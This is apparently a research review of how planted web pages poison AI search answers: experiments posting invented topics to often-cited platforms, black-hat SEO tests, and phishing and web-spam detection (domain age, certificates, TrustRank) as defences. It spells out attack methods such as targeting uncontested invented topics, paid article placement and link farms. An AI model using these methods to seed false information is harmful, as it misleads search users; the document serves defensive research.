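Liu and colleagues first examined which sites AI search products cite. They put 120 questions to ten products, six of them Chinese, and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. The 20 most-cited domains' share of a product's citations ranged from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Baidu's Wenxin. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of a product's ten most-cited domains. The researchers then tried 22 such platforms and found that 15 had low or moderate barriers to both opening an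 account and posting.

In April 2026 the researchers posted three articles, each on a different topic, to each of nine of the platforms, including YouTube, Medium and the Chinese portal Sohu. One topic was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an imaginary way to reduce bubbles in spacecraft fuel tanks. Each article contained invented names and numbers that the researchers could look for in AI search answers.

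Eight of the ten products cited the imaginary protocol within seven days. After a product first cited one of the posts, 62.9% of its later answers on the subject cited at least one of them, and 32.2% repeated an invented detail. Results were similar for ten more invented topics with three posts each. Products cited posts on nine of them, and 32.4% of all 2,100 answers cited a planted post. The exception was a scented storage box whose name the search products apparently misinterpreted or rewrote.

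Checking domain age could not have stopped any of this, because the platforms are long established. The attacker doesn't need to do the posting either. A commercial service placed articles on another invented topic for $14, and ByteDance's Doubao cited one of them within an hour.

### Topics where other pages compete

On the other two topics, the planted posts had to compete with existing pages. One topic was whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, which people had already discussed at length. Only three of the ten products cited the planted posts about it. Even after a first citation, only 18.8% of answers cited a post, and 3.5% repeated an invented detail.

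The last topic was an invented ergonomic keyboard. Again three products cited the posts, and 4.7% of answers after the first citation repeated an invented detail. The keyboard had no earlier coverage, but pages about real keyboards can help answer the questions the researchers asked: which keyboard would suit a purpose, how the invented one compared with others and whether to buy it.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the host mattered. They wrote five pairs of articles about real but little-covered travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure, length and timing but gave conflicting details. One went on a platform that AI search cited often, and the other on a platform or site that it rarely or never cited.

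In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform showed up first. The researchers then added more posts on the rarely cited hosts. The best of these appeared in an answer after 20 posts. The worst, a WordPress site that the researchers hosted themselves, got no citations in a week even with 40 posts. This is the strongest sign in any of the experiments that an independent site is at a disadvantage, but it rests on one site and one destination, and the paper does not give the site's age.

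Chen and colleagues used pages that were already online. All 1,000 relied on black-hat search engine optimization (SEO), which means tricks that break search engines' rules in order to rank higher. There were 200 pages for each of five tricks. One was the link farm, and the others were:

- Semantic confusion: mixing promotion of something illegal into copied legitimate text.
- Redirection: abusing a respected site so that it forwards visitors elsewhere.
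- Cloaking: showing search crawlers a different page from the one people see.
- Keyword stuffing: filling a page with popular search terms.

Keyword stuffing failed on all nine systems. Semantic confusion worked best, and Komo, a small commercial search product, was the most vulnerable to it. Komo retrieved 17% of the semantic confusion pages and cited 26.5% of the ones it retrieved, so even in this worst case it cited only about 4.5% of the pages.

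### How well competition explains the results

| Experiment | Host and its age | Topic | Pages | Waiting time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Personal website, age not given | Invented contest | 1 | 24 hours | Gemini and ChatGPT repeated it |
| Luo and colleagues, imitation | New site, about 3 weeks younger than its rival | Invented subject | 1 site | Not given | Perplexity treated it as official under all 8 settings |
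| Luo and colleagues, sample code | Subdomain, age not given | Invented platform | 1 site | Not given | Perplexity repeated the code under all 8 settings |
| Yesilyurt | New domain | Statistics by country | 50,000 to 60,000 at first | 7 months | ChatGPT and three outside publications used the figures |
| Makosiewicz | New official site against stories on other sites | Invented company | 1 site, 3 stories | 2 months | Almost every tool used false stories |
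| Liu and colleagues, concept | 9 established platforms | Invented concept | 9 | 7 days | 8 of 10 products cited it |
| Liu and colleagues, opinion | Same 9 platforms | Much-discussed question | 9 | 7 days | 3 of 10 products cited it |
| Liu and colleagues, WordPress | Self-hosted site, age not given | Little-covered destination | 40 | 7 days | No citations |
| Chen and colleagues, existing pages | Live sites, ages not given | Illegal goods and trending searches | 1,000 | Already online | Systems blocked 99.78% |

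The best support for the competition explanation comes from a comparison within the study by Liu and colleagues. Eight products cited the articles about the imaginary protocol, but only three cited those about the programming question. The hosts' ages cannot explain this difference, because both tests used the same nine platforms and the same article template in the same week. Liu and colleagues are rightly cautious about the cause, since the tests differed in the kind of question as well as the amount of existing coverage.

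The BBC page and both of Luo and colleagues' tests fit easily, because nobody else had written about those subjects. Stateglobe.com probably fits too, because many sites publish marketing statistics for the United States but far fewer publish them for each of 200 countries. Yesilyurt could test this by comparing how often ChatGPT fetched the pages for heavily covered countries with how often it fetched the others.

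The Ahrefs test is consistent with this if the planted stories are counted as competing sources. At first, xarumei.com was the only source on the company. After the stories went up, it was one of several, and AI answers tended to favor the more detailed accounts.

The WordPress site is the hardest case to explain. Its destination had little coverage, so it should have appeared under the simplest version of the explanation. But the researchers had also put a matching article on a favoured platform, and one good competing page may be enough to keep a new site out. Or the search products may not have visited the site within the week.

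Planted pages can also fail when they have no competition. DeepSeek did not cite the pages about the imaginary protocol or any of the ten later topics, and Claude reportedly was not misled by the hot-dog page.

An attacker's obvious response is to avoid competition. A new page claiming that kelp tablets can replace thyroid medication would compete with pages from hospitals, health agencies and encyclopedias. If the attacker instead gave the treatment an invented name and spread that name on social media, anyone who searched for it would find only the attacker's material. Liu and colleagues excluded health topics for ethical reasons, so this remains untested, but their posts on other topics did best when there was no competing material.

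It is also where an age rule would have the largest effect. If the only source on a subject is a newly registered domain, removing it leaves the system with no source to answer from. The rule would rightly block a page about a made-up treatment, but it would also wrongly block the website of a clinic that opened last week.

### Age, links, crawling and relevance

A new domain usually has few links, crawlers may not have found it, and its pages may match few searches. Any of these could keep its pages out of an answer, even if the search system never checks the domain's registration date.

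Crawling is the easiest to check, but only Yesilyurt published server logs. They show that a site without links can attract a crawler within minutes, but crawlers differ enormously, so a one-week test might be long enough for one product and too short for another. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Doubao cited the imaginary protocol after a day, while citations by ChatGPT and Wenxin increased over the third to fifth days. Stored copies also complicate such tests. The researchers deleted all the posts after day 11, but Doubao was still citing them on days 12 to 15.

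The main problem in Chen and colleagues' study is that two-fifths of their pages had ranked for trending search terms unrelated to the pages' real content. A system that only looks for relevant text will drop such pages, whatever their age.

The sample also includes only pages that had already reached Google's top 50 results for the original wording. It leaves out pages that missed the top 50 but succeed in AI search, so it cannot show which kind of search is safer overall.

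As a check, Chen and colleagues typed the AI systems' rewritten queries into Google. The original page failed to appear 98.16% of the time, almost exactly the share that the AI systems blocked at the retrieval stage. The change in wording kept the page out of the results, since Google had not become any better at spotting bad pages.

ChatGPT's perfect score has a similar explanation. It did not search the web for 75.8% of the test queries. In about seven-tenths of those cases, or more than half of all test queries, it had mistaken the search terms for a statement.

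Not all the pages were on new domains. The redirection pages had to be on a government or education site or on one of the 10,000 most popular domains, which are mostly old. They also failed nearly every time, so an old domain was evidently not enough to get a page cited.

An AI search system that favours popular sites could easily appear to penalise new domains, even if it has no access to registration data, because popular sites tend to be old and to have many links. Chen and colleagues found that most AI search systems favour highly ranked domains, and that ChatGPT's share of links to authoritative sites was nearly 50% higher than Google's.

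How a page is written also matters. Chen and colleagues built 450 test blogs under a single domain, 50 in each of nine page styles, with each blog promoting a different invented brand. They asked AI systems for product recommendations from that domain only, so the blogs competed with one another and not with the rest of the web. Seven systems opened the pages, but ChatGPT and Gemini did not.

Breaking the text into shorter paragraphs often helped most, followed by adding phrases that a system might use when rewriting the query. On Perplexity, the published percentages fit a total of 96 appearances in the retrieved results, with 27 for pages with short paragraphs and seven for plain pages. Only eight appearances reached the final references, too few to rank the styles with confidence. All the blogs shared one registration date, so domain age can't explain these differences. A study that compared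 a well-formatted new site with a poorly formatted old one could easily mistake the effect of layout for that of age.

### An experiment that would isolate domain age

To isolate domain age, researchers would need domains that differ in age but in nothing else that a search system could notice. The closest thing is a name that somebody registered years ago and never used. An experiment could run as follows:

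1. Buy unused names that are at least five years old through private sales, which preserve the creation date. Check web archives, certificate logs, passive DNS and link data, and reject any name with a past.
2. Register an equal number of new names with the same endings and a similar style.
3. Write pages to one template, give each a distinctive phrase, and assign them to the domains at random. Use the same hosting for all of them and publish everything on the same day.
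4. Divide the topics into invented, little-covered and heavily covered ones, with equal numbers of old and new domains in each group.
5. Give half of the domains in each group the same few links from cooperating sites, and leave the rest without any.
6. Ask several AI search products the same questions every day for two months. Record separately when each product crawls a page, retrieves it, cites it and repeats its distinctive phrase.

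The planted pages could be accurate. The experiment measures whether a product picks up a page, and an unusual true sentence is as easy to trace as a false one. Using accurate pages would let researchers include medicine and elections, which Liu and colleagues had to avoid.

If the products crawl the new domains later but cite them just as often afterwards, the new domains are at a disadvantage only because they are found later. If the products crawl both groups equally but still cite the old domains more, they are probably using registration dates or something closely tied to them. If a few links remove the difference, links matter more than age.

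Unused old names have an early registration date but no early certificates or archive captures, so this design tests only the registration date. Re-registered expired names have a recent registration date but a long history. Adding a group of these names would show whether search systems respond to a domain's history instead. They would be harder to match, because an old site leaves behind links and sometimes a bad reputation.

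Experiments also need more domains, because asking Perplexity about the same two sites under eight settings cannot average out the peculiarities of those sites. Researchers would need about 95 domains of each age to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between citation rates of 40% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing all three kinds of topic separately would take about 570 domains, half of them new. The new ones would cost less than $3,000 at the roughly $10 each that Yesilyurt paid. Finding 285 old names that nobody has ever used would cost more.

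## What phishing-detection studies found about registration and certificate records

Nobody has run that experiment on an AI search engine, but phishing researchers have been matching registration dates with malicious sites for almost 20 years, and some of their recent datasets cover more than a million domains. A phishing site imitates a login or payment page to steal passwords or card details. Its domain is often days or weeks old, which helps detectors find it, although registration data seem to add little once a detector has other information about the page's address and hosting. These results only partly apply to AI search engines, because someone who wants to mislead one has different reasons for keeping or abandoning a domain.

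### Why phishers keep buying new domains

Phishers abandon domains quickly because of blocklists, lists of known harmful addresses that browsers, email providers and network operators use to block traffic or warn visitors. Once a domain appears on the main lists, it loses most of its value, and its registrar may suspend it. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a constant need for single-use domains. *Understanding the Domain Registration Behavior of Spammers* (Hao, Thomas and colleagues, 2013) reported that spammers registered domains in huge numbers for the same reason.

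A phisher has little reason to wait before using a new domain, since a fake bank page can collect passwords within hours of the first email. Nosyk and colleagues found that the speed of takedowns had little effect on the number of malicious registrations, probably because even a short-lived page can pay for itself. Price and convenience mattered much more. In their statistical model, each dollar off the registration fee was associated with 49% more malicious domains. Registrars that let customers use a program to register domains or open accounts had about five times as many malicious domains as those that didn't, though these registrars may also differ in other ways.

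Automated buying makes it easy to register domains in bulk, but estimates of how often phishers do so depend on what counts as a batch. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* covers 1.52 million domains that VirusTotal first recorded between January and May 2026, and reports that 77.9% of attacker-created domains belonged to a batch. It counted any five such domains with the same registrar and creation date as a batch, so unrelated criminals' domains could qualify by chance if their registrar sold hundreds a day. Interisle, a consulting firm that studies domain abuse, reports in *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) that 37% of phishing domains were bought through bulk registration services. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) also required similar names and registration at the same time, and found a share of only 7.9%.

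Some batches are certainly real. The largest in the 2026 data has 2,168 domains, all registered through Namesilo on 6 February 2026. Many batches consist of short strings such as 10jfr.top and 10jgr.top.

### How old the domains are when someone detects them

Researchers usually measure a domain's age on the day a blocklist or security company first records it as malicious or suspicious. That age includes the time the attacker waited before using the domain and the time defenders took to notice it.

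In the 2026 data, 7.4% of attacker-created domains were at most a day old when detected, and 29.9% were at most a week old. The median age was 60 days, and 90% were under 403 days old. A rule that flags domains less than 30 days old would therefore have caught between 30% and 50% of them on the day of detection.

Even that range somewhat overstates how well the rule works, because the study left domains aged three years or more out of its age figures. It classed all of them as compromised, meaning an intruder had taken over a legitimate site. Adding them back lowers the share detected within a week to about 26%, and the share detected within 60 days from half to about 44%.

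Lim and colleagues collected 690,502 phishing domains from blocklists between July 2021 and October 2024. They classed a domain as maliciously registered if its name contained or resembled a brand, looked random, or belonged to a batch of similar names. These domains had a median age of 16.3 days when they appeared on a blocklist, but age varied by target. The median was 1.4 days for imitations of the US Postal Service and 440 days for domains used against Microsoft.

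Moura, Daniels and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Phishing Attacks at ccTLD Scale*, worked with the registries for .nl (the Netherlands), .ie (Ireland) and .be (Belgium) and had complete registration records for 28,754 phishing domains over periods of up to ten years. They found that criminals who impersonated a Dutch or Belgian company usually registered a new domain with a suitable name, while those who impersonated an international company mostly used old domains, which the researchers believe belonged to hacked websites.

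| Study | Group of domains | Period | Median age at detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* | All kinds of abuse, classed as attacker-created | January–May 2026 | 60 days |
| Lim and colleagues | Phishing, classed as maliciously registered | 2021–2024 | 16 days |
| Lim and colleagues | Phishing, classed as compromised | 2021–2024 | 86 days |
| Moura and colleagues | .nl domains used against Dutch companies | 2013–2023 | 2.5 days |
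| Moura and colleagues | .nl domains used against US companies | 2013–2023 | 4.8 years |

The 86-day figure looks too low for hacked websites, which one would expect to be years old. Lim and colleagues classified every domain that their tests did not identify as maliciously registered as compromised, so that group probably includes many domains that attackers bought under ordinary-looking names like thyroidfacts.example.

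Moura and colleagues also found that few .nl or .be phishing domains were between a week and 90 days old, so for those endings a seven-day rule would have caught almost as many as a 90-day rule. The 2026 data, with its median of 60 days, does not support such a short cutoff for other endings.

### Maliciously registered or compromised?

An age rule has little chance of catching a compromised domain, so its usefulness depends heavily on what share of phishing domains criminals registered themselves rather than compromised. Interisle's 2025 report found that criminals had registered 77% themselves, and *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) puts the share at about three quarters for recent years. Moura and colleagues, however, found that about 80% of phishing domains were compromised.

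The share of phishing domains that were maliciously registered can also change quickly. According to the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026), it rose from 64% between November 2025 and January 2026 to 80% in the following three months. The number of maliciously registered domains rose by only 5%, and most of the change came from a drop in other phishing domains, from about 308,000 to 145,000.

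Much of the disagreement is probably because the studies covered different kinds of domains. Cheap generic endings such as .top attract people who need hundreds of disposable names. The .ie registry accepts only people and businesses with a connection to Ireland, and the .be registry flagged roughly 30% of new registrations for an identity check before the domains could go live. Those rules keep out some malicious registrations but don't stop hackers from breaking into existing sites.

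The definitions are also partly circular. Interisle (2026) treats a domain as maliciously registered if it reached a blocklist within 90 days of registration, with further tests for older domains. Moura and colleagues infer from a domain's age that it was compromised. Neither classification can therefore independently show that attackers' own domains are young. Showing that would require establishing who controlled a sample of sites without looking at their registration dates.

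### How many new domains are malicious

The share of new domains that turn out to be malicious is the more useful figure for a search engine deciding how to treat a new domain. Interisle found that of the 85 million domains registered under generic endings in 2025, 8.5 million, or 10%, had appeared on blocklists by 18 May 2026. It estimates that the real share could be 20%, after allowing for later listings and for related domains that blocklists miss.

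At least 80% of new domains were probably not malicious in this sense, but the malicious share varied by top-level domain, from 4.9% for .com to 34.6% for .top and 62.8% for .mobi. A month-old .com domain is very likely to be harmless, while a month-old .mobi domain is more likely than not to be malicious. A rule based only on the date misses this difference, even though the domain name shows the top-level domain.

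### From an age threshold to prediction at registration

CANTINA (Zhang, Hong and Cranor, 2007) was an early phishing detector that used a fixed threshold for domain age. It also searched Google for the five most distinctive words on a page and checked whether the page's domain appeared among the top results. If a phishing page copied a bank's login page, the search would usually return the real bank's site instead. This text check caught about 97% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged about 6% of legitimate ones.

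The researchers then added several simpler checks, one of which treated a domain as suspicious if it had been registered for less than 12 months. With these checks, CANTINA caught about 90% of phishing pages, and its false-positive rate fell to about 1%. These figures are for all the checks combined, so they do not isolate the effect of domain age.

A 12-month cutoff would still flag almost nine-tenths of the attacker-created domains in the 2026 data. But it would also flag many others, since domains registered in 2025 made up as much as a third of the 252 million generic domains that existed at the end of that year. Some later tools kept the threshold without improving on it. The description of *PhishNet* (2024) defines age as the time between a domain's creation and expiry dates, which is the length of the registration, not the time since it began. In one place it also states the rule backwards,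 marking domains older than 12 months as phishing.

Ma, Saul, Savage and Voelker replaced hand-picked thresholds with machine learning in *Beyond Blacklists* (2009). They trained classifiers on malicious addresses from spam and phishing reports and on legitimate ones from web directories. The features included words in the address, registration and expiry dates, the registrar, and the site's host network and country. The classifiers reached 95% to 99% accuracy without using the page's content.

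Ma and colleagues also tested groups of features separately. On one dataset, the error rate was about 1.2% with all features and about 1.5% without the WHOIS and blocklist features. With WHOIS features alone, it was still only about 3%. Registration data evidently contained a lot of information, but the classifier could get most of it from other features. For instance, domains from a registrar popular with phishers may also tend to share certain hosting networks and kinds of names.

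*A Lightweight Hybrid MLP-Based Framework for Real-Time Phishing URL Detection* (2026) reports a similar result for a small neural network with 16 features. Removing its "domain intelligence" features lowered accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, to 98.89%, while removing features based on the structure of the address lowered it by 2.51 points. Removing the domain features still increased the error rate by nearly half, from 0.76% to 1.11% of addresses.

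Neither test removes only domain age. The tests are also weak evidence of how much age would add in AI search, because the features that make it redundant in phishing detection may be useless there. A phishing address often contains a brand name or a long string of subdomains, but a site with false medical advice can have a short, sensible address.

Two later systems assessed domains by their DNS behavior. Notos (Antonakakis and colleagues, 2010) scored domains by the network addresses they had used, the other domains at those addresses, and any links to known malware. It was tested on DNS traffic from 1.4 million users of an internet provider. EXPOSURE (Bilge, Kirda, Kruegel and Balduzzi, 2011) used 15 features, including how lookups of a domain varied over time, how many countries its network addresses were in, and how long other computers could store its DNS answers.

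Both approaches need a domain to have some history. Notos could not score a domain that had hardly appeared in DNS data, as is usual for a site in its first days. The signals they use have also weakened. In the 2026 data, eight of the ten network addresses with the most attacker-created domains belonged to Cloudflare, which stands between visitors and the real servers of many ordinary websites, so sharing an address with a malicious site is much weaker evidence than it used to be. Frequent changes to DNS records are also a poor signal, since Lim and colleagues found changes in only 117 of the 2,550 maliciously registered domains they checked.

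*PREDATOR* (2016) describes a system that judges whether a domain is malicious when it is registered. Every domain is zero days old at that point, so the system can't use age and relies on 22 other features. The examples in TheDomains' *2 Universities Develop PREDATOR To Find Malicious Domains As Early As Registration* (2016) include registration in batches of hundreds, variations on one name, random-looking names and names with digits. Its developers tested the system on 12.8 million .com and .net domains registered over five months. It caught 70% of the malicious ones, often days or weeks before existing blacklists did, and wrongly flagged 0.35% of the rest, according to Princeton University's *New tool detects malicious websites before they cause harm*.

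| System | Main evidence | Earliest point of use | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANTINA, with all checks | Page text, search results, domain age | Page is online | About 90% | About 1% |
| Notos | History of network addresses, malware links | Domain has some DNS history | 96.8% | 0.38% |
| EXPOSURE | Patterns in DNS lookups and answers | Domain has some DNS traffic | About 98% | About 1% |
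| PREDATOR | Registrar, name pattern, batch timing | Registration | 70% | 0.35% |

The systems were tested on different datasets in different years, so their results in the table are not a ranking. PREDATOR's detection rate is lower partly because it had the harder task of classifying domains before anyone had used them.

PREDATOR's results show that a new domain can provide useful information besides its age. If its accuracy were the same today and 4.9% of new .com domains were malicious, then out of 10,000 new .com domains it would flag about 343 of the 490 malicious ones and 33 of the 9,510 others. A rule based only on age would flag all 10,000.

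However, attackers have had a decade to adapt. Nosyk and colleagues cite researchers who argue that criminals can evade such systems by spreading their registrations over several days with gaps in between.

The registries for .nl, .eu and .uk have put similar systems into use (DNS Abuse Institute, 2023). Registries can use information that a search company cannot see. In *Using Machine Learning to Identify Domain Abuse at Time of Registration*, Robberechts (2022) bases his features partly on the assumption that malicious registrants reuse contact details or give fake ones. Public lookups now hide most of those details.

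An outsider can still see a domain's creation time, registrar and name servers. In *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches*, Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues used those three records to find batches among millions of recent registrations under generic top-level domains. Interisle reports that, in this research, for every three domains on blocklists, two more appeared to come from the same batches. A search company could use the method to find bad sites that blocklists have missed, starting from one it already knows, but it would need to check the results because unrelated customers can share a registrar and name servers.

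### What a new certificate reveals

Certificate Transparency logs offer another early warning. A phishing site needs a certificate to avoid browser warnings, and the certificate authority normally logs the certificate before the site can use it. Anyone monitoring the logs can therefore learn of a site while the attacker is still setting it up. The log entry gives the site's full name (including any subdomain), the certificate's issuer, and its start and end dates, but nothing about the page's content.

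Certificate logs can also reveal domains missing from the registries' daily lists of active domains. *DarkDNS* (2024) describes using the logs to find such domains, including some that were registered and deleted within 24 hours. The method finds a domain only if someone requests a certificate for it.

The simplest way to search the logs for phishing is to look for brand names. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) describes a pilot that used text patterns and visual inspection to find over 126,000 potential phishing domains imitating five services. The pilot did not establish how many of these were really phishing sites or how many phishing sites it missed. Moura and colleagues mention a more focused search that used the logs to identify 1,363 domains in attacks on ten Dutch banks over five months.

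Name matching misses attackers who avoid brand names. Only 8.4% of the attacker-created domains in the 2026 data contained any of 7,154 brand names. About 36% of the phishing domains that Lim and colleagues studied had a brand in the domain or subdomain.

Machine-learning classifiers can use more of the certificate, but phishing certificates are so rare that false alarms can outnumber correct ones. If one new certificate in 1,000 belonged to a phishing site, a classifier that caught 90% of phishing certificates and had a false-positive rate of 1% would raise about 11 false alarms for every correct one. *A Login Page Transparency and Visual Similarity Based Zero Day Phishing Defense* (2025) describes Phish-Hook, a 2019 classifier that uses eight features from certificate logs, and criticises it for the imbalance between phishing and legitimate examples in its data. In *Finding Phish in a Haystack*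 (2021), Drichel, Drury and colleagues built a system for testing classifiers on real log entries, where this imbalance is unavoidable.

### Why issuers and renewal dates have lost value

Free automated certificates have made phishing sites look much like any other small site. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) compared certificates from phishing, popular and little-visited ordinary domains under Denmark's .dk. Google Trust Services and Let's Encrypt, which both offer free certificates, together issued 87.4% of the certificates for phishing domains and 74.6% of those for popular domains. Let's Encrypt alone issued 87.6% of those for little-visited domains.

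Certificate lifetimes were no more useful. The median was 90 days in all three groups. The average was 109 days for phishing sites and 108 for little-visited ones. Popular sites averaged 179 days because some used certificates that lasted about 13 months.

Even that difference is disappearing. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime in stages:

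- From 398 to 200 days on 15 March 2026.
- To 100 days on 15 March 2027.
- To 47 days on 15 March 2029.

Let's Encrypt plans to cut the standard lifetime of its certificates from 90 to 45 days by 2028. New buyers can no longer get the 13-month certificates in the Danish study, which used domain lists from November 2025.

Shorter certificate lifetimes also make the latest issue date almost useless for identifying new sites. A site that replaces its 90-day certificate every 60 days has a certificate less than 30 days old about half the time. If it instead used 47-day certificates and replaced them after two-thirds of their lifetime, its current certificate would never be more than about 31 days old. A system that mistook the latest certificate for the first would then treat nearly every website as new.

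The date of a domain's first certificate doesn't have this problem, because renewals don't change it. It is most useful when compared with the registration date. If a domain was registered in 2014 but got its first certificate last week, the site may have been unused until then, so the old registration date is weaker evidence that the site is trustworthy. But an attacker who plans ahead can easily defeat this signal by getting a free certificate on the day they register the domain and leaving the site empty.

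Missing certificates are also hard to interpret. Pelekoudas and colleagues found certificates in a commercial index for only 35% of the phishing domains and 41% of the little-visited domains, and they suspect that the index was incomplete. An AI search company that relied on such an index could easily mistake an established small site for one that had never had a certificate.

### Which results apply to AI search

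The findings apply most directly to the fake shops and login pages that auditors have found in AI answers, which are often the kinds of sites that phishing researchers study and security companies already look for. But the malicious sites in AI answers are probably older than those in phishing feeds. A phisher can email victims a link on a site's first day, while an AI search engine has to find the page first. Sites that blocklists catch and registrars remove within a day or two will seldom reach an AI answer. If so, a 30-day rule would catch a smaller share of malicious sites in AI search than in a phishing feed.

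A page with false medical advice is harder to detect. For example, thyroidfacts.example might be in its first week online, with a well-written article recommending kelp tablets. Its address contains no brand name or random string, so address features and certificate matching would not flag it. The site uses ordinary hosting, and its DNS records never change. The attacker bought only one domain, from a large registrar, so a batch detector would miss it too. The domain's age may be the only signal from these studies that stands out.

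That signal would soon fade, because security companies have little reason to blocklist such a page and the attacker therefore has no need to replace the domain. Yesilyurt's site of invented statistics was still attracting citations after seven months. If a misleading page stays online for two years, a 30-day rule covers about 4% of that time, and a 180-day rule covers about a quarter.

Phishing researchers can train detectors on blocklists because security companies have already decided which sites are malicious. No comparable list covers every site that might mislead an AI search engine, and a classifier trained on phishing would learn to look for imitation brands and disposable domain names. To train a detector for AI search, developers would need a separate collection of misleading and reliable sites, with the registration date, first certificate and other records as they stood when an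 AI search engine first retrieved each page.

Batch detection could still be useful against someone who sets up dozens of sites to make a false claim look widely accepted. If forty new health sites share a registrar and name servers and were registered within a few minutes of each other, a system could treat them as one source even if it cannot tell whether their advice is wrong. An attacker could avoid this by using several registrars and spreading the purchases over a month, but that would take more work and delay the attack.

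## What web-spam research found about links and site history

Phishing researchers mostly use records that a domain has from its first days. Researchers who worked on ordinary search engines studied links from other sites, which a new domain has to earn. They were trying to counter web spam, which is pages built to rank higher in search results than they deserve. Scores based on links kept most spam out of the top results, but they could not separate a new honest site from a new dishonest one, because neither had any links yet. This was a minor problem for conventional search engines, since sites without links rarely ranked high enough for anyone to see them, but AI search engines sometimes base their answers on such sites.

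### Why search engines count links

People tend to link to pages they find useful, so a link is weak evidence that somebody thought a page was worth reading. PageRank, Google's original ranking method, also takes account of who is linking, and a link from a page with a high score is worth more. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the formula as:

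*r*(*p*) = α · Σ *r*(*q*)/ω(*q*) + (1 − α)/*N*

Here *r*(*p*) is the score of page *p*, and the sum covers every page *q* that links to it. ω(*q*) is the number of pages that *q* links to, so each page divides its score equally among them. *N* is the total number of pages, and α, usually 0.85, sets how much of the score comes from links. The last term, (1 − α)/*N*, is a small share that every page gets regardless of its links.

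Link farms exploit the free share. Suppose the owner of thyroidfacts.example sets up 20 pages that nobody else links to, each with a single link to the kelp article. Each page passes on 85% of its free share, so the article's score becomes 1 + 20 × 0.85 = 18 times what it would be without links. *Know your Neighbors* (Castillo, Donato and colleagues, 2006) mentions an earlier study that ranked 100 million pages by PageRank. Eleven of the top 20 were pornographic pages that had got there by link manipulation.

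### How TrustRank works

TrustRank modifies PageRank by giving the free share only to sites that a person has checked. It relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe exceptions. Spammers post links on message boards, and some build "honey pots", which attract honest links by offering something useful, such as copies of software manuals. These sites also contain hidden links to spam. Trust therefore has to decrease with distance from the checked sites.

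The method has four steps:

1. Rank all sites by how much of the web a reader could reach by following links outward from them. This is PageRank run with every link reversed.
2. Have a person inspect the sites at the top of the list and keep the good ones as seeds.
3. Divide one unit of trust equally among the seeds.
4. Pass the trust along links, round after round, using the update *t* = α*Mt* + (1 − α)*d*.

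In the update, *t* is the list of the sites' trust scores. *M* is a table of links whose entry in row *p* and column *q* is 1/ω(*q*) if site *q* links to site *p*, and 0 otherwise. *d* is the starting trust from step 3, which is 1/178 for each of the 178 seeds and 0 for every other site. α, again 0.85, is the share of a site's trust that moves along its links in each round. The remaining 0.15 goes back to the seeds.

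In an example web of five sites, a hospital is the only seed. It links to an encyclopedia and a blog, and both link back. A clinic that opened last week and thyroidfacts.example each link to the hospital, but no site links to either of them.

| Site | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (seed) | 1 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Encyclopedia | 0 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
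| Blog | 0 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| New clinic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| thyroidfacts.example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, the hospital splits 0.85 of its trust equally between the two sites it links to and gets 0.15 back for being the seed. The scores swing before they settle.

The clinic and thyroidfacts.example stay at zero even though they link to the hospital, because trust passes only from the linking page to the linked page. Links from the 20 farm pages would not help either, since those pages have no trust to pass on. This makes the farm worthless, as intended, but it also leaves the clinic with the same score as the farm. If the blog added a link to the clinic, the clinic's score would rise to about 0.09. A link from the blog to thyroidfacts.example would raise the kelp article's score by the same amount.

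### The AltaVista experiment

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on the 31 million sites that AltaVista, then a major search engine, had indexed by August 2003. Choosing the seeds was hard because spam dominated the top of the reversed ranking. Some spammers had copied an entire web directory to get a huge number of outgoing links. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites and dropped any that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. They inspected the first 1,250 of these and kept 178. Each had to be free of spam and belong to an identifiable organization, such as a university, government body or company.

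The test sample contained 50 sites from each of 20 groups, which were formed by sorting all the sites by PageRank and dividing them so that each group had the same total score. The top group contained only 86 sites and the bottom one 5 million, so prominent sites were heavily overrepresented in the sample. Of the 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, of which 613 were good and 135 were spam.

Sorting sites by TrustRank left virtually no spam in the top five groups. With PageRank, spam made up almost 20% of the second group and half of the ninth and tenth. Spam sites in the second PageRank group dropped an average of seven groups under TrustRank.

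The method was much weaker further down the list. The top ten TrustRank groups together were 86% good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. A search engine that accepted only those ten groups would also have discarded 45% of the good sites.

One of the researchers did all the labeling after watching search company experts at work. "Good" meant only that a site was not trying to deceive search engines, so a sincere site with dangerous medical advice could count as good. The researchers left out 22 sites that hosted personal pages because they could not classify such a mixture as good or bad. User-generated-content platforms, where Liu and colleagues had the most success placing false articles, have the same problem, so a score for the whole site is of little use for judging a single post.

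Of the 31 million sites, 13.2 million (43%) had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them a score of zero. The researchers did not consider this critical, because such sites rank low in search results anyway. For AI search, though, it is probably the most important finding, because an AI system may cite such a site when no other page covers the topic.

An established honest site can also get a low trust score if it is far from the seed sites in the link graph. For example, a patients' group for a rare disease may have many links from similar groups but none from a large university. *Topical TrustRank*, a later variant, computes trust separately for each subject to address TrustRank's bias toward larger communities.

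### Spreading distrust instead

Anti-TrustRank, from 2006, runs TrustRank's calculation in the other direction. It starts from known spam pages and passes distrust backward along links, so a page that links to spam becomes suspect, as does a page that links to that page. In a test on 18.5 million British pages, with 40 spam pages as seeds, it found spam more precisely than TrustRank did, and the spam it found had more than six times the average PageRank.

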